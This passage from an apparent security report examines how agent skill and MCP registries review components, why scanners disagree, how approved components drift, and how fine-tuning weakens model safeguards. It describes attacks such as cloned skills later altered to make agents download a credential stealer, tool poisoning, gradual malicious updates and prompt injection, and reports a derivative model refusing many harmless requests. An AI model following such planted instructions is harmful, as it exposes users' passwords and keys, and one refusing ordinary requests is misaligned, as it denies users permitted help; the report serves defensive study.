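2. **Validation.** ClawHub checks that the uploader is allowed to publish under the chosen owner's name, and that the version, files and source information are in order. A plugin with an organization's name as its prefix can only come from that organization's account.
3. **Hold.** ClawHub stores the release as pending, and nobody can find, install or download it.
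4. **Scanning.** Several scanners examine the release, including SkillSpector from the chipmaker NVIDIA, VirusTotal and, for skills, A.I.G from the Chinese company Tencent.
5. **Risk analysis.** ClawScan, ClawHub's own audit system, combines the scanners' findings with the files, the declared permissions and information about the publisher. It checks whether the component's powers match its stated purpose, and gives a result of Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious.
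6. **Decision.** ClawHub refuses the release if the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or run out of time. Otherwise it lists the release along with the audit result.

Users can report a listed component, and moderators can then hide it. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* also tells publishers how to get the scan results for a blocked release, so they can fix the problem and upload a new version.

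The pipeline is fast because no person has to read each release. The standard publishing workflow for plugins times out if the checks take more than 30 minutes. But the identity check is weak, since an old GitHub account doesn't establish who someone is, and behaviour testing is even weaker. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) note in *ClawHub Security Signals* that none of the three scanners they studied fully observes what an agent does when it follows a skill. They consider running skills in an isolated environment the most accurate test, but too resource-intensive to do easily for a whole registry.

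### Review at other agent marketplaces

Anthropic keeps a directory of MCP servers, which it calls connectors, for its assistant Claude. Anyone on a paid Claude plan can submit one. Anthropic labels a connector Community if it has passed only automated checks, and Verified if Anthropic has reviewed it for security, reliability and compatibility. Another version of the documentation says that verification "isn't a security audit". The labels don't limit what a connector can do, so they don't protect a user who ignores them.

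Yang and colleagues list the scanners used by four other skill marketplaces.

| Marketplace | Checks |
|---|---|
| ClawHub | Automated scanners, then ClawScan |
| Anthropic, Community label | Anthropic's automated checks |
| Anthropic, Verified label | Review by Anthropic |
| skills.sh | Scanners from three security companies |
| SkillMD | Its own rules, plus scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA |
| SkillsMP | No scanner |
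| skills.rest | No scanner |

Li and colleagues write that the major skill marketplaces require no security review before publication. This is no longer true of ClawHub, but it is true of SkillsMP, which is far larger by its own count of files. They also point out that people usually install MCP servers directly from code repositories, which require no review.

### When scanners disagree

Koc and colleagues tested how far a registry can rely on any one scanner. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they were studying their own employers' tools. On 31 May 2026 they collected the latest versions of 67,453 public ClawHub skills and results from three families of scanner. VirusTotal checks bundled files with about 70 antivirus engines. Static analysis searches code and text for risky patterns, such as exposed passwords. SkillSpector combines fixed rules with a language model to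 look for risks in a skill's instructions and declared capabilities.

At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, or 52.8% of the total. Only 468 skills (0.69% of the total) had flags from all three scanners, and 81.9% of the flagged skills had a flag from just one.

The 81.9% partly reflects how many skills SkillSpector flagged. It flagged 48.7% of all skills, compared with 7.7% for VirusTotal and 6.6% for static analysis, so the other two could not have matched most of its flags. But those two rarely flagged the same skills either. Of the 9,073 skills that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 586, or about 6.5%.

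The disagreement follows a pattern, which is clear when the skills are sorted by ClawScan's final verdict:

| Verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Static analysis flagged | SkillSpector flagged | No scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 (61.9%) | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 (37.8%) | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 (0.3%) | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

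A "suspicious" verdict mostly means that a skill has more power than it needs or doesn't explain how it uses that power. It isn't a milder form of "malicious". One suspicious skill, a remote control for Roku televisions, came from a known OpenClaw maintainer and worked as described, but it could also accept commands through channels that its description didn't properly disclose. Malicious verdicts usually rest on evidence of malware in bundled files, which is what VirusTotal looks for. A few rest on policy instead. For example, ClawHub blocked one browser tool for promoting ways around websites' defences against bots, even though it posed no obvious threat to the person installing it.

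SkillSpector can recognize malicious skills, despite its 6.8%. In Yang and colleagues' test, it caught 94.2% of them when it used the language model GPT-5.4 and 52.0% with its fixed rules alone. The 6.8% is probably lower because the two collections contain different kinds of attack and because ClawHub uses SkillSpector mainly to examine instructions and metadata.

No simple way of combining the scanners works well on these figures. If ClawHub had blocked every skill that any scanner flagged, it would have lost more than half of the registry. Requiring two scanners to agree would have caught at most 34 of the 206 malicious skills, because the three scanners raised only 190 flags on them, spread over 156 skills. Koc and colleagues therefore recommend weighing the different kinds of evidence together, as ClawScan tries to do.

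### Why a language model's verdict is not ground truth

These comparisons use ClawScan's verdicts as a reference point, but a language model, GPT-5.5, produced 99.6% of them. Koc and colleagues call the verdicts a "silver standard" to distinguish them from labels that people have checked. For the same reason, the 0.3% of skills with malicious verdicts doesn't measure how common malicious skills are.

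A different model might have judged the same skills differently. Yang and colleagues ran a scanner called skill-vetter on the same collection of skills with three models. It wrongly flagged 6.3% of the benign skills with Qwen3.6, 7.1% with DeepSeek-V4 and 30.8% with GPT-5.4. The ClawScan model reported high confidence in 87.1% of its verdicts, but nobody has shown how often those verdicts are correct.

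Another problem is that ClawScan reads SkillSpector's findings before it reaches a verdict, and both use language models. When both flag a skill as suspicious, ClawScan may be repeating SkillSpector's mistake. Someone who used ClawScan's verdicts to measure SkillSpector's accuracy would then count that mistake as a correct finding.

Human labels can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious, and found clear evidence of malicious intent in only 95. They classed 34 as benign and 28 as risky or of uncertain intent. Under this stricter definition, the confirmed prevalence in Liu and colleagues' study falls from 0.16% to about 0.10%. A label is only useful as ground truth if it comes with a definition and evidence that others can check, such as a record of a skill sending a password to a stranger. Koc and colleagues suggest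 having people label a sample of skills, weighted towards those on which the scanners disagree.

### How rare attacks produce false alarms

Suppose publishers submit 100,000 skills to a registry, and 0.3% of the skills are malicious. The registry's scanner has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%.

- Of the 300 malicious skills, the scanner catches 285 and misses 15.
- Of the 99,700 harmless skills, it wrongly flags 997.

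The registry gets 1,282 alarms, and only 22% of them are correct, because harmless skills outnumber malicious ones by 332 to 1.

Real scanners do worse. The table applies the error rates that Yang and colleagues measured on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills to the same 100,000 submissions. The first two scanners got their best overall results with the language model Qwen3.6. ClawHub-Mod is Yang and colleagues' name for ClawHub's own fixed rules, which are only one part of its pipeline.

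| Scanner | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 285 | 15 | 997 | 22% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 279 | 21 | about 6,300 | 4% |
| skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 285 | 15 | about 17,700 | 1.6% |
| ClawHub-Mod | 22 | 278 | 0 | 100% |

ClawHub-Mod raised no false alarms on the 591 benign skills in the test, but this is partly because it flags so few skills, including malicious ones. The sample is also small. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.5%, or about 500 false alarms per 100,000 benign skills.

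Results can be even worse on unfamiliar skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested detectors on skills from sources excluded from the training data. A simple classifier based on word frequencies caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged 62.4% of the benign ones. One configuration of Cisco's scanner wrongly flagged 1.1% of the benign skills but caught only 2.5% of the malicious ones. No detector in the comparison combined high sensitivity with few false alarms.

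Scanners in use also flag many skills. In Yang and colleagues' test, SkillSpector blocked between 7% and 22% of benign skills, depending on its settings. It recommended against installing 45.8% of the skills they crawled on ClawHub. Malicious skills probably make up at most a few percent of open registries, so nearly all of those warnings must be about skills that aren't malicious, though some of these may have other faults.

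Yang and colleagues also looked at why scanners raise false alarms. The most common cause, at 36% of the findings they analysed, was access to credentials or to data on the user's machine. One scanner blocked a phone-call service because the service sent an access key back to the company that issued it, which is how logging in normally works. The bookkeeper's bank server could easily set off the same alarm, since it has to send credentials to the bank to look up transactions.

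The usual remedy is to have a person check the alarms, as *SkillScreen* (2026), a recent detector, does for skills with high scores. At 15 minutes per alarm, the 1,282 alarms in the worked example would take one person about 320 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work. The 18,000 alarms from skill-scanner would take more than two years. Scanning is cheap by comparison. Yang and colleagues estimate that running skill-vetter on 100,000 skills would cost about $116 with Qwen3.6 and about $50,000 with GPT-5.4, which was less accurate overall.

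Checking alarms doesn't catch the attacks that a scanner misses, and some malicious skills have stayed available after scanning. Scanners that use language models had detected the malicious content in about three quarters of the attacks they missed, but rated it too mild to block or dismissed it in a later step. Lowering the threshold for blocking would catch some of these attacks but also produce more false alarms. Better instructions may reduce both misses and false alarms. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions and improved its balance of precision and sensitivity in eight of nine tests.

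### How strict review should be

If the registry in the worked example blocks everything its scanner flags, malicious skills fall from 0.3% to about 0.015% of those it lists. The registry also rejects 997 harmless skills, or about 3.5 for each malicious skill it blocks. This is easy to justify if a person clears the harmless skills within a day or two, because a skill that steals passwords does far more harm than a few short delays. It is harder to justify if the rejections are permanent. With skill-scanner's error rates, the registry would reject 62 harmless skills for each malicious one it blocked.

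Delay matters most when a publisher is trying to fix a security hole, since users stay exposed until the registry approves the new version. Apple rejected nearly 800,000 app updates in 2025. Anthropic offers no fast track, which stops large companies from jumping the queue. But it warns that review times vary with the number of submissions, so a small publisher can't know how long it will wait.

Strict review also gives the operator power over who can publish. Anthropic reserves the right to refuse or remove software for any reason, without liability to the publisher. An operator needs some discretion to deal with new attacks, but it could use the same discretion against a competitor. Governments can also demand that the operator use this power. In 2025, Apple removed 2,045 apps from national stores after government demands, 1,213 of them in Russia.

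It is hard to tell how often reviewers reject honest work. Apple later approved 387,087 submissions that it had first rejected, but its report doesn't separate developers who fixed a real problem from those who had done nothing wrong. Developers appealed 26,305 app removals, and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. Apple says the rate is low because most of the removed apps were illegal or fraudulent. That is plausible, but Apple was judging its own decisions. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*, which EU law requires, counts only 48 complaints in the year to July 2025. The number may be low because developers had few grievances or because they doubted that complaining would help.

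App-store review works less well for agent skills because strict review protects people only if they get their components from the registry that does it. Most iPhone users get their apps from Apple, but anyone can copy a skill's folder, and a publisher whom ClawHub rejects can turn to a marketplace with no scanner. Android users can also get apps from outside the Play store, where Google's security software found more than 27 million new malicious apps in 2025. A registry that rejects too many honest publishers may therefore push them and their users towards sources with no review.

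A sensible compromise is to match the review to what a component can do. A skill that only reformats invoices could go live after automated checks, while one that can send payments would wait for a person to examine it. This concentrates delays and reviewers' time where a mistake would do the most harm. ClawHub already gives each release a risk level, based on how much power it appears to have, separately from its audit result. But for skills this level is only an estimate. Li and colleagues point out that the skill format doesn't require authors to declare what access a skill needs, and that nothing in the standard enforces the declarations they do make. A reviewer who rates a skill low-risk can't be sure that it will use only the access it appears to need unless the application running it enforces that limit.

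## Changes after approval

A reviewer approves a component as it is on a particular day. Users may rely on that approval for months while the publisher keeps changing the component. *Drift* is a change in what a component is or does while its name stays the same. Most drift comes from honest work, such as fixing a bug or clarifying a description. But the approval is evidence only about the version reviewed, so after each change it is worth asking whether the approval still applies.

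### Four kinds of drift

The most familiar kind of drift occurs when someone publishes a new version. The retired accountant might add a step to the invoice-matching skill and upload it as version 1.1. If the registry keeps the approved version, the bookkeeper can go on using it. Many skill marketplaces make this difficult. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) collected skills from several of them, and only ClawHub provided version information.

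Skills change quickly once their authors start revising them. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) traced the history of 7,959 skill files in public code repositories. At least 40% had more than one version, and the median gap between versions was under three days. In 55% of the revised skills, the author had added or deleted a rule or procedure.

Changes to remote content are harder to deal with, because there may be no old version to go back to. Once the student edits the bank server, the approved version no longer exists unless the student kept a copy.

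OpenAI restricts some changes to ChatGPT apps after approval. An app's tool names, signatures and descriptions are locked after publication, and changing them requires another review, according to submission guidelines quoted by a developer in the forum thread *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*. But the tool calls still go to the developer's live server, according to a reply in another thread, *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*. The code that runs may therefore have changed since the review, even though the model still reads the approved description.

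Remote servers also stop working. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested servers on the hosting platform Smithery every week, and the share available fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.

A component's host or owner may change while its code stays the same. If the student sells the bank server to an advertising company, the lookups might work as before, but the advertising company now receives the firm's transactions. The approval depended on who was running the server as well as on its code.

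Finally, the component can stay the same while the model that uses it changes. In the same study of skill revisions, Wang and colleagues gave four models 80 tasks in a sandbox, each with a skill whose rules required a particular action. With identical skills, the models took the required action in 58%, 62%, 80% and 81% of runs. Suppose the accountant's skill includes a rule to ask the bookkeeper before paying a new supplier. If the freelancer replaces the assistant's model, or fine-tunes it again, the assistant may start skipping that step, even though the skill's text is unchanged and a tester saw the assistant follow it.

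### How often MCP servers change

Kraishan's census, which scanned servers' code for weaknesses, also compared each server's description, installable packages and remote endpoints' web addresses from one published version to the next. Of the 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry, 8,900 had more than one version, giving 37,160 version-to-version transitions.

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
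|---|---|---|
| Any change | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| Any silent change | about 3,610 | 40.6% |
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

A change is silent if the server's identifiers stay the same while their meaning or destination changes. The 40.6% is less alarming than it sounds because it counts every rewritten description, even if the publisher only fixed a typo. About 90% of the servers with a silent change had rewritten their description at least once. The percentages also exclude the 12,743 servers with only one version. Across the whole registry, 21% of servers had changed and 1.7% had moved to another host.

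The 370 redirected servers are the most relevant to security. They resemble a *rug pull*, in which a publisher wins users' trust with a harmless component and then makes it malicious. Most of the redirections are probably routine migrations, such as a student moving from a free hosting service to a paid one, and Kraishan doesn't claim that any of them were malicious. But a migration and a takeover look the same in the registry, and the protocol doesn't notify installed applications of either.

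Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was 0 days, so at least half of them changed on the day they were published. The mean was 10.3 days. Kraishan concludes that a review at installation typically describes a server that had already changed the same day. This conclusion is too strong because the median excludes servers that never changed, and someone who installs a server a month after its launch gets the corrected version. The figure is a better argument against relying on a review of the first release.

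Kraishan also found that servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If 10% of stable servers had such a finding, an odds ratio of 2.96 would mean that about 25% of servers with silent changes had one.

This doesn't show that silent changes cause weaknesses. Rewriting a description can't create a weakness in the code, and the weakness may have been there before the change. Kraishan's preferred explanation is that careless development causes both. Age could also contribute, since older servers had more findings and more time to change, and the 2.96 figure doesn't adjust for age. A registry could still use silent changes to decide which servers to inspect first, but forbidding them wouldn't make the code safer.

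The census also can't detect changes to the tools themselves, because the registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions. A publisher could let a harmless lookup tool make payments without altering anything that Kraishan compared. Liu and colleagues examined the software directly for 515 servers with published version histories, and found that publishers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and withdrawn another 22.1%.

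In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) looked for changes that give a tool more power. They ran 604 releases of 39 server packages and found 580 changes to tools' inputs that left every old request working. At least 76 of these added or widened an input that affects what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. One release of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, let the agent choose which program interprets a command. A safety rule written for the old interpreter might not work with a different one. Most of the 76 changes came from a few servers, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

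### How quickly an approval goes out of date

Suppose a component changes at random, *r* times a day on average, and a reviewer checks it every *T* days. The probability that it hasn't changed *t* days after a review is e^(−rt). Averaging this over the time between two reviews gives the share of time that the component spends under a current review:

*share under a current review = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)*

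Cho and Garcia-Molina derived this formula in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* (2000) for search engines, which must keep their copies of web pages up to date. If *r* = 0.1, or one change every ten days on average, the unreviewed share is about 5% with daily reviews, 28% with weekly reviews and 68% with monthly reviews.

The formula assumes that every component changes at the same constant rate, that changes are independent, and that any change voids the approval. It also assumes that reviews take no time and happen at fixed intervals. The table shows the unreviewed share when two of these assumptions fail. In both cases the average component still changes 0.1 times a day and the reviewer does the same number of reviews.

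| Average time between reviews | Formula | A quarter of components change 0.4 times a day, the rest never | Reviewer picks components at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5% | 4% | 9% |
| 7 days | 28% | 17% | 41% |
| 30 days | 68% | 23% | 75% |

Servers in real registries change at very unequal rates. In Bharti's 89 days of registry snapshots, about three quarters of servers never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. At a typical daily rate of 1.47%, 35.8% of servers would change within 30 days if all servers were equally likely to change, but only 11.9% did, because the same servers kept changing. So *r* = 0.1 is a high rate for the average MCP registry entry, although these records don't show changes to the code.

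If each review takes a day, the unreviewed share with weekly reviews rises from 28% to 35%, because a component may change before the reviewer finishes. But many changes are too trivial to void an approval, so the formula overstates the share of components that need another review.

The assumption of random timing does not hold for attackers. An attacker who can tell when a review has taken place would change the component just afterwards and have almost the whole interval until the next review. With monthly reviews, that is nearly 30 days, even if the component has never changed before.

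Concentrating reviews on the components that changed most in the past can miss most later changes. Bharti ranked servers by their earlier changes and found that re-auditing the top 5% caught only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions later changed, because few servers had any history of description changes. About half of all description changes came from new arrivals, which had no history.

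Bharti recommends reviewing a description whenever its *content hash* changes, and also checking the whole registry periodically. A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any edit to the file changes it. Reviewing descriptions when they change requires far fewer reviews than checking them all on a frequent schedule. In the last month of Bharti's data, the registry had about 39 description changes a day, while a weekly check of all 18,966 servers would have required about 2,700 reviews a day.

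### Cloned skills that became malicious

In August 2026, the security company Zenity reported in *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* that an attacker had copied the skills of a popular AI tool and published them under a similar name on skills.sh, a skill registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The copies were identical to the originals and harmless when they first appeared in the registry on 5 July. On 11 July, after the copies had started to collect installs, the attacker added instructions that made agents download and run a program for stealing passwords and keys.

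Neither a reviewer nor a perfect malware scanner would have found malicious instructions in the files on 5 July, though a check of the publisher's identity might have caught the imitation. The skills remained listed for another three weeks and ranked among the registry's trending skills. By 2 August, the registry's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family of related skills. This isn't the number of victims, because one user can install several of the skills or install the same one many times.

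Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and their repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report. But people who had already installed the skills had to delete them by hand, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

### Versions, hashes, pins and signatures

Several existing techniques tie an approval to the exact files that a reviewer saw. The simplest is to make published versions *immutable*, so that nobody can replace the contents of version 1.0 after its release. The attacker would then have had to publish the malicious skills as a new version. Immutable versions make it clear to reviewers when to look again, but they don't protect users whose applications install every new version automatically.

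*Pinning* a component protects against later changes, because the application then accepts only one version, or only files with a particular content hash. A user who had pinned the cloned skills on 5 July would have kept the harmless copies. But pinning only helps if the pinned version is safe, and a user who first installed and pinned the skills on 12 July would have pinned the malicious copies.

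A hash must also cover everything that can affect an agent's behavior. Zenity found the malicious command in a separate setup guide that agents opened only when they needed it, so a hash of a skill's main file alone could miss such a change. The security scanner mcp-scan used to hash only a tool's description, so it raised no warning when Ameur and colleagues gave a tool new inputs but kept its description.

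A tool's behaviour can change even when its software is completely pinned. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, installed 16 published MCP servers at fixed versions and repeatedly sent the same test requests to their tools over eleven weeks. Responses from seven of the 59 tools changed. Three of those changes came after a reinstall of the same version. Pinned software can behave differently when the other packages or outside services it relies on change, and pinning a remote address fixes only where requests are sent.

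ProbeID's own method records a tool's responses at approval and compares them with later responses to the same requests. In a test with an AI agent, this reduced the number of tasks that altered tools corrupted from 15 of 16 to 9. It missed alterations that none of the test requests triggered, and it would also miss a tool that answers correctly while secretly sending the data elsewhere.

*Signed provenance* is a cryptographically signed record of who published a component and how they built it. It would help the bookkeeper distinguish a migration from a takeover, because after a genuine move the student could sign the new address with the same key. The signature would not show this if somebody had stolen the key or the student had sold it with the server.

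A signature also doesn't show that the component is safe. In the campaign that Zenity investigated, the attacker published a malicious Python package through an authenticated channel linked to a public code repository. The code in the repository looked harmless, but the publishing process used a different file that the attacker had uploaded by hand. The record correctly identified the attacker's own account as the source of the package.

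Approvals can also be signed. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent use only servers with a signed clearance, but it leaves freshness checks and revocation for future work. Without them, a valid signature on an old clearance shows only that someone once approved the server.

### Asking for consent again

When a component changes, the application can stop using it until the user agrees to the new version. Kraishan recommends this for any server that moves to a different host. The registry would also have to version tool definitions and publish the differences, so users could see what they were agreeing to.

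At present, applications rarely ask for approval again when an approved tool changes. In September 2026, Ameur and colleagues examined how eight MCP products, including development kits, assistants and a scanner, respond when an approved tool starts to accept a wider range of inputs. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asked for approval again, and the documentation of the other two didn't mention such a check. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) reviewed MCP defences in *MCP-DPT* and found that most protect individual tools, with much less protection in the host applications and registries that would have to enforce pins and ask for consent.

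If an application asks users about every change, they stop reading the questions. In Ameur and colleagues' sample, an application that asked whenever an existing tool's definition changed would have asked 2,004 times over 21 months. Under their proposed rule, SchemaCaps, the application asks only if the new definition gives the tool more freedom, or if the program can't determine whether it does. This would have reduced the number of questions to 645. At these average rates, someone with ten servers like those in the sample would answer about 24 questions a month if asked about every changed definition, and about eight under SchemaCaps. Ameur and colleagues warn that even 645 questions could lead users to approve everything automatically, and they haven't tested the rule on users.

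The lower number comes with weaker protection. SchemaCaps ignores changes to descriptions, so it can miss tool poisoning, and it accepts updates that only narrow a tool's inputs. A publisher could use either kind of update to hide a harmful change in the tool's code. Neither rule triggers a new approval request if the attacker changes the code but leaves the whole definition unchanged.

An attacker can also get around consent by changing a tool gradually. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes attacks made up of small updates that wouldn't raise an alarm individually but together make a tool malicious. Comparing each update with the last fully reviewed version, not just the previous release, makes these attacks easier to detect.

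### When pinning delays a security fix

The main objection to pinning is that it delays repairs, as slow review does. If the software company publishes a fix for the bookkeeper's mailbox server, an assistant pinned to the old version can be in more danger than before, because attackers can compare the two versions to find the flaw.

How much this matters depends on how many updates are real fixes. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, studied 84,200 skills with several revisions each and identified 876 changes that skill authors had made for security reasons. The researchers scanned each skill before and after the change and counted the serious risks the scanner reported.

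| Scanner | Fewer serious risks | No change | More serious risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 15.2% | 72.3% | 12.5% |
| Snyk | 10.8% | 81.8% | 7.3% |

These results weaken the case for installing every "security" update immediately, but they don't show that most of the updates were useless. Scanners miss many weaknesses, so they may also miss fixes for them. And fixing a single weakness that attackers are already using can matter more than hundreds of minor changes.

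Updates can also cause damage by accident. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 13.7% and 14.4% worse on tasks after realistic changes to the servers' tools. A firm that pins its components can test an update on old invoices before using it on new ones.

A short waiting period is a reasonable compromise for ordinary updates, but it works only if somebody examines new releases in the meantime. Security researchers spotted the two malicious Python packages in the Zenity case within two hours of publication, so a one-day delay would have protected users from both. It would have done almost nothing to protect them from the malicious skills, which stayed up for three weeks.

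Urgent fixes need a faster route, in which a reviewer immediately checks the differences from the approved version. The publisher's claim that an update is urgent isn't enough, since an attacker would say the same. If a review isn't possible within hours and attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the bookkeeper's firm can switch off the mailbox server and read the invoices by hand until the new version is approved.

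## What fine-tuned models inherit from their base model

Pinning keeps the freelancer's model from changing, but it doesn't show whether Alibaba's safety tests of the original Qwen model still apply to it.

A model's *lineage* is the series of models it descends from and the steps between them, such as fine-tuning or quantizing. The original model is the parent, the derivative is its child, and two children of the same parent are siblings. A base model and all its descendants form a family. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) describes the family of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. The family had 147 members over five generations. Granite 3.1 had 18 children (five fine-tunes and 13 quantized versions), only two of which had children of their own.

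*Inheritance* means that a child keeps a property of its parent. For safety, it helps to separate three possibilities:

- **Inherited file vulnerabilities:** the derivative's files use the same unsafe format as the parent's, so an attacker could hide a program in them.
- **Inherited behaviour:** the derivative repeats the parent's factual errors or biases, or reacts to the same hidden trigger phrase.
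- **Lost safeguards:** the derivative helps with harmful requests that the parent refused.

A model's file format and its behavior need different tests. A file scanner can detect an unsafe format, but it can't show whether the model still refuses to help someone forge a prescription.

Suppose a clinic's programmer fine-tunes a well-tested base model on 15,000 harmless questions and answers about symptoms. The new model answers patients' questions better. If the base model had the wrong maximum dose for a drug that the new data never mentions, the new model will probably give the same wrong dose. The base model's refusals of harmful requests are less likely to carry over. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters to make the training answers more probable, and none of the clinic's training answers is a refusal, so refusals can weaken as a side effect. A programmer who tests only ordinary medical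 questions will see the improvement but miss any weakening of the refusals.

### The experiment with 150 checkpoints

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured this effect and how much it varies. They fine-tuned two small models that already followed instructions, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. The training data was 14,624 general questions and answers from one of two public datasets, Dolly or Alpaca, in versions without safety-related questions.

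Each training run made five passes through the data, and the researchers saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after every pass. They repeated each run with five random seeds, numbers that determine chance details of training such as the order of the examples. With two models and two datasets, this produced 100 checkpoints, and a control experiment added 50.

The researchers then gave the models 440 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Another language model judged whether each answer gave substantial help, and the harmfulness score was the share of requests that got such help.

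Fine-tuning substantially raised the score for both models on both datasets, but the size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. In the most extreme case, the Llama model after four passes through Dolly scored either 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440.

Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, also affected some of the results. The Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the Mistral models showed no clear difference. The Llama ranges overlapped so much that a researcher who had trained only one model might have concluded the opposite. Repeated tests of a single checkpoint at 0.7 also gave different scores, which generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for their base models.

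In the control experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions. It ended up far less harmful than the models trained on the original answers, so most of the damage seems to come from the new content or style of those answers rather than from the training procedure.

These results make a single safety score hard to interpret. A published score for "Llama fine-tuned on Dolly" describes one run, and the next person to follow the recipe may get a noticeably more harmful model. Developers making claims about a recipe should report the range of scores over several seeds. The clinic has an easier task because it will use one particular model file, so variation between seeds no longer matters. It can test that file several times at the temperature it plans to use.

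The score also counts all compliant answers equally, however harmful they are. When asked for hate speech, one Llama checkpoint complied with something essentially harmless, while a Mistral checkpoint wrote highly toxic text. Both base models are small, so the experiment can't show how much fine-tuning would weaken the safeguards of a large current model. However, Fraser and colleagues cite earlier studies with similar results, including one where training on grade-school maths problems weakened the safeguards of a Llama 2 model.

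### Safety changes in published derivatives

People who publish derivatives use many different recipes, some designed to remove safeguards. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, November 2026) compared 11 public derivatives with the instruction-following models they came from, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. It used 15 benchmarks and converted the results to scores out of 100. The table shows six of the derivatives, and negative numbers mean the derivative did worse than the original model.

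| Derivative | Base | Resisting harmful requests | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Llama | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Abliterated (refusals deliberately removed) | Llama | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Llama | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| Sushi-Coder (programming) | Qwen | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful (trained on harmful data) | Qwen | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (using tools) | Qwen | +18.5 | −29.7 |

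Eight of the 11 derivatives became worse at resisting harmful requests and three became better. A derivative's stated purpose was a poor predictor of the change, since the programming model lost far more resistance than the one trained on harmful data. The tool-using model resisted more harmful requests, but it also refused many more harmless ones, so it may just be refusing more of everything.

The Llama group lost 4.9 points on average and the Qwen group gained 0.7, but neither figure describes a typical derivative. The Llama average includes Meta's original model from before instruction training, which is an ancestor of the instruct model, not a derivative. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. Han and Takahashi also chose the models by hand. They filtered about 2,700 derivatives of four base models by keyword and quality of documentation, then picked a varied group that deliberately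 included unsafe ones. Publishers who document their work may be more careful than most, which would make the group safer than typical derivatives, while deliberately including unsafe models would make it less safe.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, started from the most downloaded derivatives and compared 75 fine-tuned models with their parents. In 19 cases the publisher had retrained all the parameters on labelled examples, and the median success rate of prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in text that the model reads, rose by 22 percentage points. In 16 cases the publisher had trained only a small set of parameters, as with an adapter, and the median change was zero.

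Chen and colleagues therefore recommend adapters when safety is the priority, but they are too confident, because Fraser and colleagues also trained adapters and still got much more harmful models. The two studies used different models and tests, and 16 cases are too few to establish a general rule.

The risks of merged models are harder to predict. Chen and colleagues found that the risks of eight merged models were usually close to those of either the safest or the riskiest parent, and rarely near the parents' average.

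### How vulnerable model files spread

Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can contain commands, which run as soon as someone loads the file. A newer format, safetensors, stores only the parameters.

In October 2026, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged for this and similar weaknesses.

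| Where the flagged models turned up | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |
| Parents of other models | 136 | 419 child models |

Most of the packages were container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, so a company could be using a flagged model without having downloaded it from Hugging Face. One of the flagged models, medalpaca-7b, is a medical model with 32 models fine-tuned from it.

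The table measures exposure, not successful attacks. Some flags may be false alarms, and a code repository can name a model that nobody runs. The most frequently mentioned model was a test file from Hugging Face.

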